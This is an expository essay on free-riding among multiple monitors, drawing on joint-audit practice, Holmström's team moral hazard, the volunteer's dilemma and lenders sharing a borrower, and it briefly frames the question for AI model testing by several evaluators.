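# Free-riding among multiple monitors: economic theory, joint-audit evidence and the testing of AI models

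## What it means to have two auditors, and why the number of checkers matters

A monitor is anyone whose job is to check another party's work or claims, such as an auditor, a lender, a code reviewer or a safety tester. Checking takes time and money, but when several monitors check the same thing and one catches a flaw, the others share the benefit without doing the work. Each therefore has a reason to check a little less and rely on the rest, which economists call free-riding. Financial auditing offers a long record of the problem because some countries have required companies to hire two audit firms at once. Denmark did so for about 75 years before ending the requirement.

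A similar question arises for AI models. Developers test their models before release, and private outside evaluators and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute may test them too. Does each added tester increase the total amount of testing, or do the developer and the other testers cut back in response?

### What an auditor does, and for whom

A company writes its own accounts. Shareholders, banks and suppliers rely on them but mostly cannot check them, so an outside accounting firm examines the accounts and gives an opinion. The purpose is to raise the confidence that users can place in the accounts, according to IRBA's *Guide for Registered Auditors* (2024), issued by South Africa's audit regulator. The firm judges where errors are most likely and tests samples there instead of checking every transaction. Once it has enough evidence to support a conclusion, it signs a report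 stating whether the accounts follow the applicable accounting rules "in all material respects". An error is material if it is big enough to sway someone who relies on the accounts. The signed report offers reasonable assurance, but not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or honest error.

The company under audit still pays the auditor, although boards have put some distance between its managers and the choice of auditor since the 1970s. In that decade the Cohen Commission, an American inquiry into auditors' responsibilities, described a company's management as the "present buyer of the service" (quoted in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, 1986). In the European Union, the selection is now normally run by the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and its audit. Over 95% of the committees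 that answered a survey for the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) reported being in charge of the tender.

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 why this might matter, in an argument that Simunic and Stein summarise. If an auditor learns a client's business over time, later audits cost less than the first, so firms competing for the client will bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss in later years, when the fee exceeds the cost. The client can dismiss the auditor before it recovers that loss, which gives the client leverage. DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients offset this leverage. A firm caught giving in to one client may lose many others, so a large firm has more to lose than a small one. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown the learning curve,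 on which the whole argument depends, to be significant in practice.

DeAngelo also supplied the definition of audit quality that most later work starts from. It is the probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". (Strictly, she meant the probability as the market assesses it, since investors can act only on what they believe about an auditor.) Written out, that is

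quality = P(the auditor finds the error) × P(the auditor reports it, having found it).

Finding errors takes effort and skill, and reporting them takes independence from the client. By DeAngelo's definition, an auditor who finds eight material errors in ten but reports only half of those has a quality of 40%, while a less thorough one who finds five and reports them all has a quality of 50%. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng also cite a broader definition by DeFond and Zhang (2014), "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which includes the state of the accounts themselves. DeAngelo's definition is more useful for thinking about two auditors, because a second firm can change the chances of finding and reporting an error by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

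Nobody can observe either probability directly. When an audit ends with a clean opinion, an outsider cannot tell whether the accounts were sound, the auditor missed something, or the auditor found something and didn't report it. Inspectors can learn a little more by reading the auditors' files. According to the European Commission, national regulators reviewed 737 audit files, mostly in 2021, and made an average of 2.6 findings per file. But a finding means the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, and the accounts may still have been right.

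### Joint audits and the arrangements that resemble them

In a joint audit, two or more independent firms share the work on one set of accounts, sign one report and are jointly responsible for it. According to *Joint Audit*, a research review by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), the firms also coordinate their planning and review each other's work. In a single audit, one firm does the work and signs the report.

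In a joint audit, as IRBA describes it, the firms agree on one overall strategy and decide together how large an error must be to count as material. They then divide the fieldwork by subsidiary, location or item in the accounts and put the division in writing, though they may work on the most important areas together. Each firm also reviews parts of the other's file during planning, during the fieldwork and before they conclude. At the end they form one opinion, which every firm signs.

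In a joint audit, the firms split the work and then examine each other's share, according to *Joint Audit in France* (2022) by H3C, the French regulator at the time. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues distinguish this from a "double audit", in which all the work is done twice. IRBA writes that, under international standards, the nature, timing and extent of the work are the same in a joint audit as in a single one.

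If two firms each put in half the hours that one firm would have needed, that alone is no sign of free-riding, because they have divided the labour. A firm free-rides when it does its own half less thoroughly, or skims its partner's file, because it counts on the partner to have done the job properly. Saving effort is probably easier in the cross-review, since a light reading of someone else's papers takes little time and may never be noticed.

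Three other arrangements also put more than one pair of eyes on the accounts, and people often confuse them with joint audits.

The most common arrangement is a single audit with an internal second review. The firm appoints an experienced person from outside the audit team, the engagement quality reviewer, to check the team's main judgements before the report is issued. This is a real check, but the reviewer answers to the same firm, which earns the fee and bears the blame. The European Commission lists these reviews among the areas where inspectors repeatedly found the same failings in the same firms. Some reviews were late or poorly documented, and some firms ignored deficiencies in the reviews when they evaluated and paid their partners. A reviewer whose pay does not depend on the quality of the review has little personal reason to look hard for problems. An audit report signed by two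 partners of one firm is not a joint audit either, because a joint audit requires two firms.

In a divided audit, different firms audit different subsidiaries of the same group. One firm typically audits the group accounts and some of the subsidiaries, and another audits the rest. If the firm auditing a Spanish subsidiary overlooks a false invoice, the firm auditing a German one won't catch it, because it doesn't examine the Spanish subsidiary's records.

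A shared audit has one signatory, which hands part of the work to another firm, often a smaller one. IRBA also calls this a subcontracted audit and counts it as a form of single audit. The subcontractor forms no opinion, signs no report and carries no direct responsibility for the one that the main firm issues. Its part can be minimal. (The vocabulary varies by country, unfortunately. ICAEW's *Shared and joint audits*, from the English institute of chartered accountants, uses "shared audit" for what is called a divided audit above, so a British proposal for shared audits may have nothing to do with subcontracting.)

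In a joint audit, two separate firms have something to lose from the same error. IRBA holds each joint auditor responsible for the other's work as well as its own, and when its inspectors examine a joint audit, both firms receive the same result. According to ICAEW, the law in many countries also lets the victim of a negligent audit recover the whole loss from either firm. None of the other three arrangements ties two firms to one opinion in this way, so joint audits are the natural place to look for free-riding between audit firms.

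### Where companies must have two auditors

France, the main case, has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966 and later extended the rule to other companies that publish group accounts, to banks and to political parties. Denmark required them of listed and state-owned companies from 1930 until 2005. Elsewhere the rule has usually covered only financial firms. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues list Canadian banks from 1923 to 1991, Swedish banks until 2004 and Swedish insurers until 2010.

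The position in South Africa is less clear. The same review dates the bank rule there to 1990–2003. Yet BusinessLIVE's *Banks have to thread the needle of joint auditors and rotation* (2018) reported that the central bank was keeping a two-auditor requirement for big banks. *Comment letter Discussion Paper on Joint Audits for insurers* (2021), from the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants (SAICA), still described joint audits as compulsory for large banks. Some form of the requirement evidently continued after 2003 or was later reintroduced. SAICA also noted that the banks kept choosing the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the largest audit firms), so the rule had done little to bring in smaller firms.

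Haldia complains in *Shining a light on audit reforms* that joint audits are established in India only at scheduled banks and state-owned enterprises. ICAEW also lists Belgium, for financial companies. The widest count comes from *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a briefing by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) that the French regulator cited in 2022. It estimates that joint audits occur in as many as 55 jurisdictions, but they are voluntary in 22 of these. Another 17 are African states that share the OHADA system of business law, and IFAC says only that most of them "are understood to require" joint audits. The briefing also lists rules for particular sectors in Bulgaria, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, Liberia and Saudi Arabia.

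Counting the countries that use joint audits overstates how common the practice is, at least in Europe. According to the European Commission, joint audits made up 16% of the audits of public-interest entities (such as listed companies, banks and insurers) in the EU and Norway in 2021, and 87% of those joint audits were in France. Joint audits in all the other countries combined made up roughly 2% of public-interest entity audits. Researchers have had few places where they could compare large numbers of joint and single audits, and most of what they know comes from France and Denmark.

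### Two heads, or two half-efforts

The case for a second auditor starts from the idea that two heads are better than one. Kuben Naidoo, then deputy governor of South Africa's central bank, defended the bank rule on this basis, telling reporters that joint audits give "a higher level of quality assurance", according to BusinessLIVE. H3C argued that a second firm encourages scepticism and makes it harder for an auditor to grow too familiar with the managers it is checking. It cited two French companies, Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud, where it said having two auditors brought problems to light. Those examples deserve some caution, because a regulator chose them to defend its own country's rule and a list of problems found doesn't show how many errors two auditors missed.

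Suppose, for illustration, that one firm working alone finds a given material error 60% of the time. If a second firm repeated the whole audit just as carefully, and its misses were unrelated to the first firm's, the pair would find the error 84% of the time, since both would miss it only 16% of the time (40% of 40%). This double audit is the most optimistic case. It also ignores overlap, which is the part of one monitor's effort that finds only what another would have found anyway. Two firms with the same training and similar software may well miss the same errors.

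In a joint audit, the error falls in one firm's share of the work, and the other firm sees only the file. If the cross-review catches a quarter of the errors the first firm misses, the pair finds the error 70% of the time, which is still better than the 60% for one firm alone.

That result holds only if the first firm works as hard as it would have done alone. If it relaxes because it knows the second firm will review the file, and its detection rate falls below about 47%, the two firms together do worse than one firm alone. If the second firm relaxes too, and catches a tenth of the first firm's misses rather than a quarter, the gain disappears once the first firm's rate drops from 60% to just under 56%. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore agree on the logic but disagree about how much each firm cuts back when it has a partner, and how much the partner's review makes up for it.

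Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe the pessimistic view, in which one auditor relies on the other's work and the evidence behind the joint opinion becomes less reliable. They expect the danger to be greatest when the pair includes a technically weaker firm, usually a small one. Joint responsibility gives each firm a reason to read its partner's file with care, because each suffers from the other's mistakes. But it also means that a careful firm shields a careless partner, much as a shared mark shields a careless student in a school project.

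A second firm may help more with reporting errors than with finding them, since a manager who wants to hide a problem has to persuade two auditors instead of one. In France, joint auditors who disagree must say so in the published report. In South Africa, if only one joint auditor believes that the client has committed a "reportable irregularity", IRBA still requires that firm to report it. Even a firm that has done little checking of its own can refuse to sign. But Deng and colleagues (2012), whose model Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarise, concluded that joint audits can also make it easier for a client to shop for a favourable opinion, and that two firms competing for the client's goodwill may each try to please it.

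## Why each monitor does less when others also check

How much a firm cuts back when it has a partner depends largely on what it would lose if both missed an error. A monitor's stake is the share of the loss from a missed flaw that it expects to bear. A firm that audits alone and would bear the whole loss has a full stake. If two firms would split the loss equally, each has half a stake and therefore half the incentive to look for the error.

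The same problem arises in any team that shares what it produces. Suppose two partners own a restaurant and split the profits equally. One of them could add £100 to the profits by staying an extra hour, and she values that hour of her time at £60. The hour is worth working, but she would keep only £50, so she goes home. Giving her 70% of the profits would persuade her to stay, but her partner would then get 30% and have even less reason to stay late himself.

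### Holmström's theorem

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1982) proved that no way of dividing the proceeds solves this problem if nobody can observe how hard each member works. Border (2004) gives the full proof in lecture notes on the article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*.

In a team of two or more members, each member chooses how much effort to make and bears its cost. The team's output, measured in money, rises with each member's effort. Only the total output is visible, so a member's pay can depend only on that total. The members divide the whole output among themselves, which economists call budget balance.

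The best outcome for the team as a whole is the one that maximises output minus everyone's effort costs. To reach it, each member i should keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it produces:

extra output from i's effort = extra cost to i.

But a member who looks after her own interests counts only the part of the extra output that she will keep, so she stops where

(i's share of each extra pound) × (extra output from i's effort) = extra cost to i.

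The two conditions agree only if she receives the whole of each extra pound, and the same must hold for every other member. This is impossible with two or more members, because their shares of a pound can add up to only one pound. Under an ordinary profit share, members stop too early.

Border calls this argument a "fake proof", because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. A contract might instead pay a bonus for hitting a target, and the general proof covers that case too. Suppose everyone is working at the efficient level and output then comes in £100 short. Any member might have caused the shortfall by slacking. At the efficient level the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces, so whoever slacked saved roughly £100 worth of effort. Deterring that member takes a pay cut of at least £100 or so. Since nobody knows who it was, the contract has to cut everyone's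 pay by that much, which in a team of five comes to £500. But the team is only £100 short, and under budget balance total pay can fall by only £100. (The "roughly" disappears as the shortfall gets smaller.)

### An outsider who takes the difference

Holmström's remedy is to give up budget balance. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus that more than compensates for her effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses add up to less than the output. A member who slacks even slightly loses her whole bonus, and so does everyone else.

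Somebody outside the team has to collect whatever the members do not get. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains why the members can't just promise to throw the money away. Once output has fallen short, they would all rather cancel the contract and share what there is, whereas an outsider with a claim to the money will enforce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) calls this outsider a "budget breaker" and treats the argument as one reason why firms have outside owners. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist so that somebody can watch the workers. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, Holmström replied that even shareholders who watch nobody are useful, because they can claim what the workers forfeit.

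The remedy has weaknesses. Rasmusen points out that the outsider profits when the team fails, and so might help it to fail. A member who expects a colleague to slack also has no reason to work, since the bonus is lost anyway. According to VoxEU, all-or-nothing pay stops working when luck affects the result. This is a serious limitation for monitors, because a careful auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

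Some ways round the theorem need no outsider. Holmström assumed that members value each extra pound equally. Rasmusen shows that members can deter slacking by lottery if they dislike risk enough or can afford large enough penalties. After a shortfall, either one member chosen at random pays a fine to the rest, or everyone pays a fine except one member chosen at random, who takes everything. The Royal Swedish Academy also cites later work by Legros, Matsushima and Matthews, which found that balanced-budget schemes can often get close to the efficient result. But a court is unlikely to fine one of two audit firms by lot, so the simple case of a shared loss remains the natural starting point for auditors.

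### What happens to detection

The joint result of monitoring is an avoided loss. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from real audits. Several monitors look for the same flaw at the same time, without seeing how hard the others are looking. Monitor i finds the flaw with probability pᵢ at a cost of k·pᵢ²/2, where a higher k makes checking more expensive. Each extra percentage point of detection therefore costs more than the last. Misses are independent across monitors, and if every monitor misses the flaw, the loss is L.

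A monitor that bears a share sᵢ of the loss keeps raising its effort until

k·pᵢ = sᵢ·L × (the chance that all the others miss the flaw).

Adding a second monitor can shrink the right-hand side for two reasons. If the monitors divide the loss, each one's share falls. The chance that all the others miss the flaw also drops below 100%. This second effect comes from overlap and would reduce effort even if each monitor bore the full loss.

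If L/k = 0.4, one monitor that bears the whole loss finds the flaw 40% of the time. With two monitors bearing half the loss each, the condition becomes p = 0.2 × (1 − p), so each finds the flaw one time in six. Both miss it 69% of the time (five-sixths of five-sixths), so together they find it only 31% of the time. Three monitors bearing a third each together find it 29% of the time. In this example, dividing a fixed loss among more monitors makes detection less likely.

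If two monitors each bear the full loss, the condition is p = 0.4 × (1 − p). Each finds the flaw 29% of the time, and at least one finds it 49% of the time. A planner minimizing the total of the loss and both monitors' costs would choose the same effort levels, because the planner would also count the whole of L when setting each monitor's effort.

A monitor that would find 40% of flaws alone finds 29% when a fully committed colleague joins it, and 17% when the two also split the loss. Both falls are examples of crowding out, in which one party checks less once another party also checks. But only the second fall, from 29% to 17%, leaves the pair checking less than it should.

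The table shows the expected loss plus the cost of checking, first for the original flaw and then for one that matters twice as much relative to the cost of finding it.

| L/k | Monitors and stakes | Each finds | Together they find | Loss plus checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One, full loss | 40% | 40% | 0.320k |
| 0.4 | Two, half each | 17% | 31% | 0.306k |
| 0.4 | Three, a third each | 11% | 29% | 0.302k |
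| 0.4 | Two, full loss each | 29% | 49% | 0.286k |
| 0.8 | One, full loss | 80% | 80% | 0.480k |
| 0.8 | Two, half each | 29% | 49% | 0.490k |
| 0.8 | Two, full loss each | 44% | 69% | 0.444k |

With L/k = 0.8, even two monitors with full stakes find fewer flaws than one working alone, 69% against 80%. The lone monitor raised its detection rate to 80% because nobody else would catch what it missed, and the last few percentage points added a lot to its checking costs. Two monitors at 44% each spend much less in total, and the saving (about 0.12k) is larger than the rise in the expected loss (about 0.09k), so the lower detection rate doesn't make the overall outcome worse. In this model, two monitors with full stakes find more flaws than one only when L/k is below about 0.62.

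In the upper half of the table, when L/k is 0.4, the two monitors with half stakes find fewer flaws than one alone, but the total cost is slightly lower because they save more on checking than the extra misses cost. A drop in detection therefore doesn't prove waste, even where free-riding caused part of it. The waste is the difference between the total cost of 0.306k and the 0.286k that the same two monitors could have achieved.

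That comparison assumes that L covers everybody's losses. In auditing it may not, since investors and suppliers can lose money that no auditor repays. If outsiders lose as much from a missed flaw as the monitors do combined, the ranking reverses, and the pair with half stakes costs more than one monitor (0.583k against 0.560k).

Two firms that merely divide a loss can't each have a full stake in it, for the reason Holmström gave. A regulator could give both a full stake by acting as the budget breaker, fining each firm the whole loss and keeping whatever the victims do not need. Reputation may have some of the same effect without a regulator. If two firms sign the same bad accounts, clients may leave both, and the business one firm loses does not reduce what the other loses. How much clients punish each firm is an empirical question, and so is whether a firm can pay its share at all, since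 insolvency changes the stakes.

The model fits a double audit better than a joint audit, because in a joint audit the two firms' work overlaps mainly in the cross-review. It also treats the monitors as equally skilled, but paired audit firms often differ in skill. Still, it shows that extra checkers can make a system worse even when no one behaves unusually badly. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about organisations that assign two or more people to a task that any one of them could do.

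### When one volunteer is enough

In the detection model, a monitor can check a little more or a little less, but some decisions are all or nothing. For example, two auditors may both notice an odd payment, and either could demand an explanation from the client's chief executive. Only one of them needs to do so, and each would prefer it to be the other because the conversation would be awkward.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and connects it to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each of n people decides whether to act, at a personal cost c, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise nobody receives anything.

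The easy solution is for exactly one person to act, but that requires everyone to agree on who it is. If the players are alike and cannot coordinate, the standard prediction is that each acts with some probability p that leaves all of them indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all n − 1 of the others wait too. The two are equally attractive when

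(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b,

and the chance that nobody at all acts is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, two people will both fail to act only 1% of the time. With ten people, nobody acts about 8% of the time, and this figure approaches 10% as the group grows. Each person acts 90% of the time in the pair but only 23% of the time in the group of ten. A player is indifferent between acting and waiting only when the chance that all the others wait equals c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. That chance is the same for any group size, but each player is less likely to act in a larger group, so the chance that nobody acts is higher.

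Changing who bears the burden doesn't remove the problem. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) found that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the people who offer has to do the job. In a version by Weesie and Franzen, volunteers split the burden equally, which makes each person more likely to volunteer, but larger groups still provide too little.

Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. They could explain the difference by allowing for some randomness in people's choices, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers by chance.

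Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with each of 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In the group of about 100 at the lower cost, 21% of people volunteered, whereas the formula implies fewer than 1% would. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, though there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

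The groups of three did much worse. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5 (the formula gives 35%), and 59% had none when it cost €8. These results are more relevant to auditing, where the group is usually a pair. So the fear that no one in a large group of monitors will act seems exaggerated, but a small group may well stay silent when speaking up is expensive. However, students playing once for a few euros are in a very different position from firms with a fee to protect.

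### Adding up, best effort and weakest link

Whether an extra monitor helps also depends on how the monitors' efforts combine. Building on work by Jack Hirshleifer, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) distinguishes three cases: a system's reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the largest single effort (best shot) or the smallest (weakest link).

The total-effort case applies when two firms examine the same transactions, or several reviewers read the same file for the same kind of mistake. Varian assumes that each extra hour costs a given agent as much as the last, which leads to an extreme form of free-riding. Suppose firm A, which has more at stake, wants ten hours of checking in total, and firm B wants six. If A does ten hours, B has no reason to add any, so A does all the work. In the detection model above, both monitors did some work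 because each found extra detection increasingly expensive. Here, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the checking, even if another firm could do it more cheaply.

In Varian's model, total effort stays the same when more identical agents join, each with its own stake. The ideal amount of effort rises because more agents depend on the system, so the gap between actual and ideal effort grows. In the detection model, total detection fell when monitors had partial stakes, because they split one fixed loss instead of each adding a new stake.

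The best-shot case applies when a flaw is so well hidden that only the most thorough search will find it, such as an error in a complex valuation that a generalist would not understand. A second, lighter search adds nothing. Varian finds the same pattern of free-riding here as in the total-effort case, with one agent doing all the work. The volunteer's dilemma is similar, since one person's action is enough and any further volunteers waste their effort.

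The weakest-link case works differently, because no agent can rely on another to make up for its own neglect. If a manager who wants to hide a fraud knows which subsidiary's auditor is less careful, the manager will hide it there, and extra care by the other auditor will achieve nothing. Each auditor therefore has a reason to match the other's effort but not to exceed it. If the two are alike, the best outcome they can settle on is efficient, and this holds for any number of auditors. But they may instead settle at a low level of effort, each doing little because the other does little.

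This reassuring result depends on an opponent who finds the weakest spot, or on something else that makes extra care elsewhere worthless. An honest mistake in a German subsidiary is worth catching however badly another firm audits the Spanish one. If the two firms share the losses from each other's mistakes, each again bears only half the loss from mistakes in its own part of the work. A joint audit probably combines these cases. The divided fieldwork resembles a weakest-link problem when someone is deliberately hiding a fraud, while the cross-review adds one firm's effort to the other's.

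Varian also shows that when agents have different checking costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can check cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include somebody for whom checking is expensive. In a total-effort system, fining the agent with the lowest checking cost an amount equal to everyone else's losses restores the right amount of work. In a weakest-link system, Varian finds that the law generally has to set a standard of care and penalise anyone who falls below it.

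The analysis so far assumes that no agent can see what the others are doing. Varian also considers the total-effort case when one agent moves first and the other can watch, and he finds that reliability stays the same or falls. If firm A, which wants ten hours of checking, goes first and visibly does nothing, firm B will do the six hours it wants. A may well prefer this to doing ten hours itself. Varian therefore advises letting the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio, in this case B, go first. B will then do nothing, and A will do all ten hours because it can't rely on B.

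## Lenders who share a borrower: what changes when monitors can see each other's effort

In the detection model, neither monitor could see how hard the other was looking. Two financiers who back the same company can sometimes get round this by hiring one accountant between them or by agreeing in writing how much each will check. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, compared financiers who can tie their efforts together in this way with financiers who can't. (The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final version by Khalil and colleagues in 2007.)

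### A borrower who knows his own profit

Each of two financiers puts up half the money for a project. The borrower runs it, and only he learns how much profit it makes. He would like to claim that it made very little and keep the rest. The financiers can demand payments from him, and they can also monitor him. Monitoring here means anything costly that proves how much profit there was and recovers some of it, such as hiring accountants or going to court. If the financiers make efforts p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, they verify a share

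q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

of the profit and divide it equally. Efforts of 0.5 each verify 75% of the profit rather than all of it, because part of the work overlaps.

Before anyone knows the profit, each financier offers the borrower a choice between a larger payment with light monitoring and a smaller payment with heavy monitoring. Monitoring takes a share of the profit, so it costs the borrower more when his profit is high, and he then prefers the larger payment. If he claims that his profit is low, he pays less but faces heavier monitoring.

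The financiers recover little by examining a borrower who has made only £1m. But a borrower who has made £3m might pose as one who made £1m, and heavy monitoring of low claims makes that pose expensive. How much monitoring is worthwhile at a given profit therefore depends on how likely it is that the borrower has made more. The model measures this with a ratio:

h = (probability of a higher profit) ÷ (probability density at this profit).

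If profits are spread evenly between £1m and £4m, h is 4 minus the profit in millions. It falls to zero at £4m because no borrower can make more than that.

### Three ways to share the monitoring

The benchmark is a pair of financiers who merge and act as one. They raise the effort p of each half of the merged firm until

extra cost of effort = (1 − p) × h.

The factor (1 − p) reflects overlap, since extra effort by one half helps only with profit that the other half has not verified. If profits are evenly spread, merged financiers monitor every profit level below £4m.

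Now suppose the financiers share a single monitor, splitting its cost and whatever it recovers, but each sets its own payment terms with the borrower. Since each gets only half of what the monitor recovers, one might expect too little monitoring. In fact there is more than before:

extra cost of effort = 2 × (1 − p) × h.

To see why, suppose financier A wants more monitoring. The borrower has to agree to it, so A must accept a lower payment in return. But B's menu also sets a lower payment for a borrower who accepts heavy monitoring, because heavy monitoring normally goes with low profit. The borrower therefore saves on his payment to B, and A can give up less to persuade him. This gain to A exactly offsets the half of the recovered money that goes to B. A gets the full benefit of extra monitoring but bears only half of its cost. B is in the same position, so the two end up with more monitoring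 than they would have chosen together. The imbalance was the opposite in the detection model, where each monitor bore the whole cost of its own effort and received half the benefit.

In the third arrangement, each financier monitors separately and cannot see the other's effort. When A monitors more heavily, less hidden profit remains for B to find. The borrower then minds B's monitoring less and picks a more heavily monitored option from B's menu. B's effort rises, but by less than A's did. If r is the amount by which B's effort rises for each unit that A adds, the condition becomes

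extra cost of effort = (1 − p) × [h × (1 + r) − (profit ÷ 2) × (1 − r)].

If r were 1, this would be the same as the condition for common monitoring. When effort is unseen, r lies between 0 and 1, which discourages A for two reasons. Its own effort brings forth less effort from B, and B's payment falls by less, so A has to give up more to persuade the borrower. B still collects half of whatever A recovers. As a result the financiers monitor less than they would with a common monitor, and above some level of profit they stop monitoring and take a fixed payment, much as a lender does on an ordinary debt. (In the other two arrangements the total payment keeps rising with profit up to the very top, more like a dividend.)

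Setting r to 0 gives a lower bound on monitoring with unseen effort. With evenly spread profits, monitoring at this bound stops when £4m minus the profit equals half the profit, at about £2.67m. The bound is not an equilibrium, because the borrower always adjusts his choice from B's menu at least slightly. In equilibrium, the financiers stop somewhere between £2.67m and £4m.

The table shows the share of profit that the financiers verify if, for illustration, an effort of p costs each of them £3p² million and p cannot exceed 0.5.

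| Profit | Merged | Separate contracts, common monitoring | Separate contracts, unseen effort (one equilibrium) | Lower bound for unseen effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | 56% | 75% | 56% | 50% |
| £2m | 44% | 64% | 40% | 27% |
| £3m | 27% | 44% | 13% | 0% |
| £4m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the equilibrium shown, monitoring starts at the merged level, falls below it as profit rises and stops when profit reaches about £3.3m. At high profits, monitoring is below the merged level in every equilibrium with unseen effort. Khalil and colleagues also prove that in some equilibria monitoring is below the merged level at every profit short of the maximum, provided h does not fall too quickly as profit rises. With evenly spread profits, h falls too quickly for their proof to apply, but the result still holds for the costs assumed in the table.

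### Why expectations about the other monitor matter

The table shows only one of the equilibria with unseen effort. They range from close to the lower bound to close to the common-monitoring level, and they differ in r, which depends on how each financier writes its menu.

If B's menu leaves B's effort almost fixed, A's monitoring draws little extra effort from B. A then has little reason to monitor heavily, so it offers a similar menu, and B's low effort is the best reply. If instead each financier expects the other's effort to respond strongly, both monitor a lot. The costs and stakes don't determine which outcome occurs, so two pairs of monitors in identical positions could behave quite differently, and a monitor's low expectations of its partner may be partly self-fulfilling. Two auditors could similarly get stuck at a low level of effort in Varian's weakest-link case.

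Monitors who can see each other's effort may do less in total. Varian showed that this can happen when one agent moves first and the other watches. The financiers with a common monitor avoid the problem because they commit in advance to efforts that rise together, so neither can cut its share and leave the other to make up the difference. Joint auditors see some of each other's work when they review each other's files, but agreeing on who audits which subsidiary doesn't settle how much effort each firm will put in.

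More monitoring isn't always better in this model, either. Profit is fixed before anyone checks, so monitoring only moves money from the borrower to the financiers and uses up resources. If welfare means the combined gains of all three parties, the best arrangement spends the least on monitoring. The average results for the example above, in millions of pounds, are as follows (rounded, and before subtracting the financiers' investment).

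| Arrangement | Spent on monitoring | Borrower keeps | Financiers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| Common monitoring | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Unseen effort (same equilibrium as above) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 1.35 |

Common monitoring leaves everyone worse off than merging does. When financiers can't see each other's effort, free-riding makes their return slightly lower than under merging, but total welfare is higher because they waste less on checking. The financiers would always merge if they could. Their second choice depends on how likely different profit levels are. In Khalil and colleagues' example, the financiers lose 0.333 to monitoring costs and the borrower's share when they merge, and 0.375 with common monitoring. With unseen effort, they lose less than 0.356 if very low profits are common, but about 0.5 in an equilibrium with almost no monitoring when the lowest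 possible profit is higher.

This welfare ranking should be applied to audits only with great care. Khalil and colleagues leave out the possibility that the borrower's effort affects the profit. If monitoring also stops a manager from wasting money, or a bank from lending to a company that is about to fail, less monitoring causes real losses and doesn't just divide the same profit differently. Their account of how monitors respond to each other is probably more useful than the ranking in other settings, because it does not depend on counting the borrower's gains as welfare.

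### When two monitors do more than one

Adding a second monitor can also raise the total amount of monitoring, even without a common monitor. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) studies two regulators who oversee one company. The company can work to lower its costs, but its managers can also inflate the costs and pocket the difference. Regulators can look for this "self-dealing" directly and can also set a target for total cost. In the paper's main example, regulators who choose their monitoring independently do more of it than regulators who coordinate.

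The cost targets are part of the explanation. When monitoring makes self-dealing harder, the company finds it easier to work on genuine savings, and each uncoordinated regulator counts this as an extra benefit of its own monitoring. In the example, this effect outweighs free-riding. Caro Burnett and Carrasco also attribute the difference from Khalil and colleagues' result to their own assumption that the two regulators' efforts reinforce each other instead of overlapping. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Khalil and colleagues note that if efforts reinforced each other in their model, there would be even less monitoring, since more effort by one financier would crowd out effort by the other. It also seems to matter what else the monitors can do.

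A second lender can also reduce the cost of monitoring. If each extra hour of checking costs a bank more than the last, two banks can do the same amount of work more cheaply than one. According to Khalil and colleagues, Carletti (2004) uses a model to weigh this saving against the losses from duplicated work and shared benefits, and concludes that borrowing from two banks may be preferable because a single bank monitors too much.

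### Who monitors a syndicated loan

Syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders finances one borrower, offer a way to test some of these ideas. One bank, the lead arranger, negotiates the terms, investigates the borrower and recruits the other lenders, known as participants. Afterwards it usually deals with the borrower on behalf of all the lenders.

Appointing a lead solves one of the problems above. According to Khalil and colleagues, the lead prevents participants from making the side deals with the borrower that cause excessive monitoring when financiers share a monitor. But it creates another problem, because participants cannot easily tell how carefully the lead is checking. Economists have long regarded the lead's retained share, the part of the loan that it keeps, as its main reason to be careful.

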